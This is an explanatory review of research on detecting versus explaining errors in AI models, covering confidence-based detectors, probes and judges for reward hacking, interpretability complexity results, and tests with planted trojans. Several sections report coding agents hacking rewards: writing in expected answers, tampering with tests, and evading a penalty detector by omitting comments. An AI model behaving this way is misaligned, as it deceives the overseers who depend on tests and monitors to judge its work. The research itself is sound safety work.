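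To find the cause, staff compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This didn't explain why goblins also appeared outside Nerdy. But staff then found that, over the course of training, mentions without the Nerdy instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. The habit had spread beyond Nerdy, probably helped by reusing a model's outputs as training examples.

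GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Anyone who knew only about the cluster would have expected few goblins from it, since it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, which required deciding which other creatures to filter. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be tics too, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The evidence for the cause is good but incomplete, because OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the reward, which would be the decisive test.

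Each task needed information that the previous one had not supplied. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that benchmarks can show when a model fails, and sometimes how, but not why or what would fix it. Even describing a cluster of failures can be hard. In the *PRIME* slides on image classifiers, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024) say that failing inputs are easy to find, but ask whether anyone can describe in words what those inputs share.

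### Ways of flagging an error

The most direct way to flag an error is to compare the output with a known answer. This works on test sets, but in ordinary use nobody has the answer, and even a test set can mislead. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 programming problems, each with visible tests to pass and others kept hidden. They were looking for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one is suspicious. But some genuine attempts failed a hidden test because they missed an unusual case. In three cases, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, passed both sets with a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general.

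When the correct answers aren't known, researchers can use the model's own confidence to detect likely errors. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the method that later detectors were expected to outperform. The last step of a classifier, called softmax, turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The method uses the highest probability as the model's confidence and flags answers where it is low.

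| Images | Wrong answers | Average confidence when wrong | AUC | Precision for errors, averaged over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 | 48% |
| 10 kinds of object | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 | 43% |
| 100 kinds of object | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 | 62% |

AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong. The confidence figures were poor estimates of the chance of being right, and the digit classifier labeled random noise as a digit with 91% confidence. But right answers still generally received higher confidence than wrong ones. Precision was highest on the hardest images, where AUC was lowest, because errors were more common there.

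Language models can also overestimate their chances of success overall while still ranking problems better than chance. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 research problems in mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62%, and it resolved nine problems, but the estimates ranked the problems with an AUC of 0.71. Confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones much better on familiar material. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the best model reached an AUC of 0.90, and only 1.7% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 10.8% for another model in the same test.

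This method works least well on confident errors. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. Asking a model to check its own answer helps only partly. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B checked its own answers to trivia questions and approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones.

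A second model may not share the first one's confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the answer and measure how improbable it finds each of the T tokens (words or parts of words):

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

The surprise is 2 if the second model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 100 if it gives each token a probability of 1/100. On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure averaged an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia, the first model's own uncertainty sometimes did better.

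Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that both models make. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time when their errors overlap as much as possible. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this overlap in pairs drawn from 15 open models and found that up to 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. Researchers can detect some of these errors without knowing the answers by checking whether a model contradicts itself. A model that accepts both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72" must be wrong about one of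 them. But a model that accepts the first and rejects the second is wrong about both and still consistent, so this check misses its errors.

A probe trained on activations from right and wrong answers can flag a likely error before the model has written anything, which may be its main advantage. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven fairly small models and found that output confidence detected errors better than the probes in every model above 410 million parameters. Probes also tend to learn features specific to their training data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on one benchmark often fail on others, though non-linear probes transferred better in five of six tests.

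Finally, a second model can read the output and judge whether it is acceptable. Gabor and colleagues found that most of the judges they tried made few errors on clearly stated problems, although their test included only 12 cases of misbehaviour. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built a harder test from 517 long coding sessions in which the hacks were subtle and emerged gradually. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it saw one at a time, on a measure that counts both missed hacks and false alarms. They scored judges separately on naming the type of hack, which is a step towards describing it.

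A judge may give a reason for its verdict, but the verdict can be right even when the reason is wrong. The other methods give no reason.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, and 1,000 of them are faulty. A detector catches 95% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
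| Sound | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,940 alarms, 950 are real, or 8.7%. In general, if a share π of outputs is faulty, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π))

For half its alarms to be real, this detector would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand correct outputs. Accuracy doesn't show how useful the detector is, a problem Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about for rare classes. The detector classifies 99.0% of outputs correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

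The alarms are still useful, because a reviewer who reads the 10,940 flagged outputs instead of the full million will see 95% of the faults. If a second detector had the same hit and false-alarm rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, checking the flagged outputs with it would leave about 900 real alarms and 100 false ones. The work on shared errors gives little reason to expect such independence.

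### Catching a coding agent that cheats

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect reward hacking and reported the probes' hit rates at fixed false-alarm rates. They had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempt programming problems, with up to three tries at each. In some runs the model could edit both the tests and its program, and in others only the program. They prompted it to pass the tests "by any means necessary", because shortcuts were otherwise too rare in some conditions to study.

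The collection holds 173,561 runs. GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of them after seeing the problem, the tests before and after the run, the final program and the results. A run counted as a shortcut if the agent had tampered with the tests, written the expected outputs into the program, added special cases for the visible inputs, or bypassed the evaluation. A fixed rule labelled the rest honest because they had failed the visible tests and not changed them. A person who checked 305 runs, with some help from a language model, agreed with 97% of the labels.

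The main probe gives each token i a score from the activations hᵢ at two of the model's 36 layers, and averages the eight highest:

uᵢ = w·hᵢ + b,  run score = (1/8) Σ (eight largest uᵢ)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Using only the highest scores makes sense because an agent can cheat in one line of a long program. Jiang and colleagues trained the probe on runs from 375 problems and tested it on 40,552 runs from 315 other problems. A fifth of the test runs contained shortcuts. They set each alarm threshold on half of the test problems and applied it to the other half.

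| Detector | Shortcuts caught at 0.1% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe | 79.1% | 92.0% | 98.8% |
| 22 features of the final files, no activations | 44.0% | 74.6% | 93.6% |
| Several probes plus the file features | 91.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 48.0% | 68.4% | 76.0% |

AUC shows little of this difference. Averaged over individual problems, it was 0.987 for the main probe and 0.985 for the file features, but the two perform very differently when one threshold is used for all problems. On a simpler task with a planted bug in the grader, *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that plain checks of the output did as well as probes.

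With a fifth of the runs cheating, about 96% of the main probe's alarms are real at the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. If one run in a thousand cheated, about 8% would be. Jiang and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment, with a neutral prompt and tests that the agent couldn't edit. Only 37 of 4,000 runs contained a shortcut. At the same threshold, the probe caught 27 of them and flagged about four honest runs. This is much better than expected from a 1% false-alarm rate, because the actual rate fell to 0.1%. However, the 37 shortcuts came from only ten problems.

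What a probe detects depends on its labels. When the researchers counted only successful cheating as positive, the resulting detectors were poor at recognising attempts on the runs with editable tests, and most ranked these attempts below honest work. The earlier *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) labelled text by whether it came from a model trained on reward hacking or one that was not. A probe trained that way could learn to recognise the model instead of the cheating. The probes of Jiang and colleagues also transferred unevenly to a different coding environment, where the main probe's AUC fell to 0.634 while a variant reached 0.917.

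A high score doesn't show whether the agent deleted a test or wrote in an answer. It also doesn't show whether the agent cheated because of the prompt, the difficulty of the problem or something in its training.

### What an alarm is good for

A flag is enough to block an output, send it to a person or a stronger model, or have the model try again, even if the cause of the suspected error is unknown. Gorbett and Jana propose uses of this kind for their disagreement measure. Each use has a drawback. Blocking every flagged output in the example above, for instance, would discard 9,990 correct ones.

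Retrying often fails to correct an error. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged as wrong and 27% of those it had not. But only about 28% to 40% of the new answers were right, whether or not Gemma had flagged the original. Even when a retry succeeds, it corrects one output without fixing the fault that produced the error.

*Detection Without Correction* tried to correct false answers by pushing the model's activations along the direction that a probe uses to detect errors, but this failed in all seven models. The activations that reveal an error need not be the ones that produce it. Lee and colleagues also note that many features influence several behaviours, so changing one can have side effects.

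Training against a detector can sometimes remove a fault without anyone explaining it. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a penalty proportional to a cheating detector's score. Without the penalty, the agent cheated in 82% to 91% of its passing solutions. Strong penalties cut this to between 1% and 5%, and the agent solved more problems without cheating. When the penalty was capped at half the reward, cheating stayed at 81%, because a detected cheat still received a higher reward than an honest failure. A strong penalty based on a word-frequency detector also failed. The agent learned to write shortcuts that the detector missed, largely by leaving out comments, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. The researchers could see this because they had other ways to check for cheating, which a developer with only the detector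 used for the penalty would lack.

An alarm is also weak evidence of intent. Gabor and colleagues flagged any edit to the test files, and in six cases Google's Gemini had deleted the testing script, but its solution was correct each time. They suspect that it had learned in training to clean up after finishing a task. The agents in *HACKTRACE* had permission to take shortcuts, so an agent could set off the alarm by doing what the prompt asked.

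Predicting whether the cheating will recur takes further experiments. When Jiang and colleagues removed the permission from the prompt for runs with uneditable tests, shortcuts fell from 22% of runs to 0.9%. When they deleted "by any means necessary" from the prompt for editable tests, the rate went from 16.3% to 19.5%. They concluded that those agents tampered with the tests because the files were editable, so locking the files would do more to prevent tampering than rewording that prompt.

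## Is explaining an error harder in principle?

OpenAI noticed the goblins well before it found their cause, but one case may reflect only the tools its staff had. There are four general arguments that explaining an error is harder than detecting it: explanations are harder to check, several may fit the same evidence, computing them can take far more work, and a model may detect a flaw that it can't describe.

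"Explaining" an error has two senses in these arguments. One is saying what is wrong with an answer, as a critic does by pointing out that the third digit should be a 4. The other is saying why the model wrote the wrong digit, which requires finding the cause and usually takes more work.

### Checking an explanation

Researchers score an error flag by comparing it with a label. They seldom have a list of true causes to check a causal explanation against, so a wrong explanation can go unnoticed for longer than a bad detector.

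In formal subjects, though, even an explanation of an error can be checked against a known answer. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), language models judge proofs that a program has also checked. A model that calls a proof wrong gets the point only if it reports the same error as the program, such as a rule applied to a formula that doesn't hold at that stage. Some errors can't be traced to a particular line, as when a proof runs to completion but derives something other than its target.

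*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a way to check objections when nobody has the correct answers. A critic has to support each objection with a witness, which is evidence that lets a verifier decide whether the objection is correct within a fixed budget. For example, a list that a program leaves unsorted is a witness against the claim that the program sorts every list. Such a list may take days to find but only a moment to check.

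A witness shows what is wrong with an answer, but no single witness can establish what inside the model caused the error. Researchers therefore have to test a causal claim by checking its predictions. For example, if misleading parameter names caused Gemma's mistakes about a piece of code, renaming the parameters should reduce those mistakes, and it removed most of them. Testing a causal claim takes more experiments than checking a flag, and an experiment is informative only if a rival explanation predicts a different result.

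The argument also assumes that the label is right, whereas the pneumonia records would have counted a low risk for asthmatics as correct.

### Doctor or male?

Lee and colleagues use a translation example to show how two explanations can fit the same observations. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar requires a choice, so the masculine is a valid translation. Lee and colleagues ask whether the model chose it because of the profession.

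For simplicity, they suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron whose activation makes the model write the masculine "el". The neuron may respond to doctors or to males, and only sentences that break the training data's pattern can show which. The table adds two more possibilities, that the neuron responds to anyone who is a doctor or male, or only to someone who is both.

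| Person in the sentence | Responds to doctors | Responds to males | Responds to either | Responds only to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Female nurse | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |

The sentences about a female doctor and a male nurse distinguish all four possibilities. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is choosing gender by profession, and researchers can use the neuron to detect this in a single sentence. Lee and colleagues conclude that if the neuron responds to males, its role in choosing the gender does not imply bias.

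That conclusion means the neuron is not at fault, but the model still may be. Nothing in the English sentence indicated that the doctor was male, so an earlier part of the network must have added the masculine gender, and may have inferred it from the word "doctor". To find out, a researcher could trace the signal back, or put other professions into the same sentence. If the model made them all masculine, it would probably be following the Spanish default.

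The same problem occurs in real models. Lee and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to represent refusing a request. Researchers had identified it in chat-formatted text, but it did not generalise to ordinary web text.

New inputs can also only help researchers choose between explanations that somebody has thought of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock. The network used a Fourier transform, a technique based on waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. If they had tested only the ways people add, they would not have found it.

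### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Even experiments inside the network may leave many explanations consistent with the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

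The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two ways to compute XOR and testing whether the network used either. One method checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks separately for "only A" and "only B". The researchers tested each method by swapping activations between inputs, much as others did with the carried digit in addition. Both methods passed perfectly, fitting the network in a total of 159 different ways.

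As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. It fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, at least up to four, so networks with many tasks may have fewer rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can obtain several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis.

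Detection doesn't have this problem. Trying the four combinations of 0 and 1 is enough to establish that the network computes XOR on clean inputs, whichever of the 45,543 readings is right.

Whether it matters that several explanations fit depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which several explanations are acceptable if they all predict and control the network well. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. Someone who wants to remove an error can accept two explanations that imply the same repair, and can try both repairs if they differ. But a network that can produce the same error through several circuits may keep producing it after an engineer disables one. Underdetermination is therefore a strong objection to the claim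 that someone has found the only mechanism, and a weaker objection to a claim about which change will stop the error.

### Finding the smallest reason

Running a network on one input is fast. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how much harder it is to compute the reason for the output. Their models answer yes or no from n features that are each 0 or 1. In their example, a journal uses a model to reject papers. A sufficient reason for a rejection is a set of the paper's features that guarantees it whatever the other features are, for instance having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. The full list of a paper's features is always a sufficient reason, though a useless one, so the researchers ask for a small one:

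given a model M, an input x and a number k, is there a set S of at most k features such that M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S?

Suppose there are 30 features and k is 10. Testing one set of ten by brute force takes about a million runs of the model, one for each of the 2²⁰ settings of the other 20 features. There are about 30 million sets of ten, so testing them all takes about 30 trillion runs.

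Complexity theory classifies such problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked that quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Σ₂ᵖ is a level above both and contains questions of the form "is there a set such that, for every way of filling in the rest, …?" #P contains problems of counting how many solutions exist. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

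| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features give a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

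Neural networks are the hardest type on the first three questions and tie with linear models on the fourth. Whether trees or linear models are harder depends on the question. A decision tree is easy to follow from question to answer, but finding the smallest reason for its answer is NP-complete.

The table also shows that detection takes little computation only when someone already has the output and knows what it should have been. Checking whether a small change to the input could reverse the output is partly detection, because such a change could make a correct model go wrong. Barceló and colleagues also prove that a network can imitate any logical circuit. It follows that deciding whether a network ever gives a forbidden output is NP-complete. Detection and explanation are therefore both hard when a guarantee over all inputs is required, and finding the smallest sufficient reason is one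 level harder.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) reports similar results for circuits. Deciding whether a network contains a circuit within a given size limit that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Approximating the smallest circuit is also hard.

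The problem is easy if the goal is less demanding. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the output and contains at least one component whose removal would change that output. For a single input, a researcher can find such a circuit by removing components one by one until the output changes, then putting the last one back. This takes polynomial time, but the resulting circuit may be much larger than necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated way to discover circuits with provable guarantees, so rigorous results are possible even though the general problem is hard.

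Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. They imply that every method will be slow on some networks, but those may be networks that no one would train. Barceló and colleagues, for example, prove that reversing the output is hard by encoding a known hard graph problem in a network's weights. They acknowledge this limit and suggest looking for the properties that make a network hard to interpret in practice. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, argues that advances in computing already provide most of the benefits expected if P equalled NP, while encryption remains secure. This suggests that typical cases can be much easier than the worst ones.

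The results also assume P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in December 2026. If P equalled NP, the problems in the first three rows of the table would all be in P. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof shows that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity at least as hard to compute as the counts in the table's last row. But the proof does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) points out.

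### Saying what is wrong

People can often tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to say how. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues measured a similar gap in language models. They trained models to answer questions, to judge whether an answer had a flaw, and to state the flaw. In one example, a summary described the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The story ended by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so the right criticism was that the setting is a video game.

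To compare the three abilities on one scale, the researchers had a model write two answers to a question and measured the quality of the one selected:

- G, for generation, is the average quality of an answer with no selection.
- D, for discrimination, is the quality when the model's own judgment of which answer is less likely to be flawed decides.
- C, for critique, is the quality when the model criticises each answer and a person picks the one with the less serious valid criticism.

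If D is higher than C, the model can recognise bad answers that it can't usefully criticise. On four artificial tasks, a program with access to the correct answers replaced the person. Both D and C were higher than G, except where a model could not do the task at all. Whether D was higher than C depended on the task.

| Task | What counts as stating the flaw | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising part of a text | A shortcoming that a person accepts as valid | D |
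| Satisfying a logical formula | A clause that the proposed values violate | D |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | C |
| Alphabetising words | A missing or extra word, or two words in the wrong order | C |
| Answering reading questions | A wrong answer and the right one | C |

C's advantage comes partly from the method. The person or program checks each criticism against the truth, so a model can offer criticisms it has little confidence in, while D depends on the model's judgment alone. For summaries, Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a labeller's writing style and know that this labeller's answers tend to be flawed, so it would detect bad answers without having noticed any flaw in them. The gap between D and C on summaries stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability.

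The criticisms were still useful to people. Labellers looking for flaws that someone had deliberately hidden in summaries found 27% on their own and 45% with the model's criticisms. About the same share of the criticisms they submitted was valid in both cases, so the help didn't simply make them less careful.

Those models date from 2022, and later ones criticise much better. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers. It also made up some bugs, though OpenAI reports that people working with the critic made up fewer than the critic did alone.

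A model can still recognise an error without stating it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recover from a mistake inserted into their reasoning and reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake. In one example from *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic trained in two stages could detect an error after the first stage, but gave advice that led to a correct answer only after the second.

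Performance also depends on what the model is asked to do. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), models recognised faulty science questions when asked to judge them but often answered the same questions as if nothing were wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the most trouble detecting missing steps in a chain of reasoning. Unlike a contradiction, a missing step isn't in the text, so noticing it requires knowing what should have been there.

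A critic can also produce a detailed explanation of an error that doesn't exist. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics sometimes rejected correct programs after working through the code and getting a step wrong. A reader who can't follow the code can't easily tell such an objection from a sound one.

All these experiments concern flaws in answers. A critic that correctly says the story is set in a video game hasn't explained why the summariser missed it. The gap between D and C is therefore evidence that stating a flaw can be harder than noticing one, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to find the flaw's cause.

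### When the explanation has to come first

Detecting an error requires a standard that the output violates, and sometimes nobody has that standard until they understand the error. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security weakness that no one has discovered. Reviewers would label programs that contain it as safe, and a detector trained on their labels would learn to do the same. If a critic explained how an attacker could get in, reviewers could check the explanation and label the program correctly, but they would need the explanation first.

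An answer can also be right for the wrong reason. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. The label is correct when an angler is holding the fish, so comparing outputs with labels doesn't reveal the problem until someone tests a photograph of a fish in water. The translation of "doctor" is similar, since no single sentence contains a mistake.

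Researchers can sometimes find such faults without understanding the mechanism. Lee and colleagues discuss models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On popular datasets, such models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Researchers found these shortcuts through intuition and by carefully changing the test examples, without explaining the network's internals, but they had to suspect a shortcut first.

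Rare faults cause a different problem. If a share π of outputs is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one fault in N independent outputs is

1 − (1 − π)ᴺ

For a 95% chance, N has to be about 3/π. A fault that affects one output in ten million therefore takes about 30 million outputs to find, and someone still has to recognise it. If its trigger never occurs in the test data, this testing won't reveal it. A person who understands the mechanism can construct the triggering input directly, as the researchers did with the three-bathroom apartment.

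Whether explaining an error is harder than detecting it depends on what people already know and how complete an explanation they want. If the output has a trusted label, detecting the error takes one comparison, and any causal explanation takes more work. Without a label, it may be easier to start with a partial explanation. For example, learning that a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves is enough to suggest a photograph it will misclassify, and doesn't require finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the classifier on every input.

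## Do explanation tools reveal faults nobody was looking for?

Explanations have revealed some hidden faults in image classifiers. Researchers using heatmaps found that one classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Ordinary testing misses such faults because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, the test images often contain the same misleading patterns as the training images. But a few successes don't show how often the tools miss faults, since unnoticed faults go unreported. To measure this, researchers began planting faults in classifiers and checking whether explanations exposed them.

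### Birds against the sky

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in the training data, the model and the images it received after training. They tested 15 feature attribution methods.

| Fault | How the researchers planted it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird against sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
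| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | A mislabelled image got much the same map as it did with its correct label |
| Damaged weights | Reset a trained network's weights, layer by layer | Guided Backpropagation and several related methods barely changed |
| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things | Some maps looked like those from a network trained on clothes |

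The classifier trained on the misleading backgrounds could sort pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the planted pattern. The researchers compared each method's map with an ideal one that highlighted only the background, on a scale where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two scored below 0.08, although they had done best in ROAR, the test that deletes pixels and retrains the model.

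The researchers also asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs with each classifier's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. They firmly rejected the one trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but mostly because its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the one that relied on backgrounds, with medians of 2 or 3. Most said the map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on predictions because they could judge dog breeds for themselves, and might not rely on them in an unfamiliar field.

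### The hospital tag

Those maps came from images that contained the misleading background. Someone checking a classifier for unknown faults may not have such an image, or may not recognise it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

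They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on the added signal, they measured how often adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class, j:

spurious score = P(model predicts j with the signal added | model did not predict j without it)

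Adebayo and colleagues called a classifier faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then measured how similar pairs of maps looked, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for tags on hand X-rays, where classifiers estimated the patient's age group.

| What the comparison tests | Maps compared | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
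|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a known signal (high is good) | Faulty classifier on tagged images; ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Missing an unknown signal (high is bad) | Faulty and normal classifiers on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarms (high is bad) | Faulty and normal classifiers on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| False alarms (high is bad) | Normal classifier on tagged images; ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 |

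Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag, but it also highlighted the tag when the classifier ignored it. This fits the earlier finding that its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, since a tag has sharp edges whether or not the classifier uses it.

The gradient's result in the second row is better than Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion suggests. A similarity of 0.37 is weak on their scale, so the faulty classifier's maps did differ from the normal one's. But an engineer with only the faulty classifier has no other maps to compare, and the map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight a tag. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

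Two other types of explanation had the same limitation. TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept the user names and illustrates with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers asked about them. When they asked only about medical concepts, the results for the faulty and normal classifiers were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. If the user supplies a tagged image, more of the top-ranked training images have tags, but the user has to know which image to supply.

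Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers. They told some participants, but not others, about the possible signals. The median ratings, where 5 is a definite recommendation, were as follows.

| What people saw | Normal, blind | Normal, told | Faulty, blind | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
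| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the blind groups rejected the faulty classifier. Those shown SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image) or TCAV rated it 3, while people who saw only predictions rated it 4, so these explanations raised some doubt. Among people who knew what to look for, only those shown TCAV rejected it.

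All three methods therefore work better for confirming a suspected fault than for finding a new one. The user has to supply an image that contains the signal or name the concept, and someone who can do that has already done much of the searching.

### Why a fork became a cicada

Feature synthesis tools can get around this by constructing the image. They adjust a picture, or a patch pasted into one, until the classifier strongly predicts a chosen class. The result may show what the classifier responds to, even if no photograph in the user's collection contains it.

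In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested such tools on trojans, faults someone implants so that a particular trigger produces a particular wrong answer. They implanted 12 trojans, four of each type below, in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

| Type of trojan | Example of a trigger | Network's answer | How often it worked |
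|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the photograph | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style | The whole photograph restyled after an image of a jaguar | Vizsla, a breed of dog | 98.1% |
| Natural feature | A fork that happens to be in the scene | Cicada | 30.8% |

The trojans lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 2.9 percentage points. Casper and colleagues first gave 16 attribution methods images that already contained the patches, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the patches.

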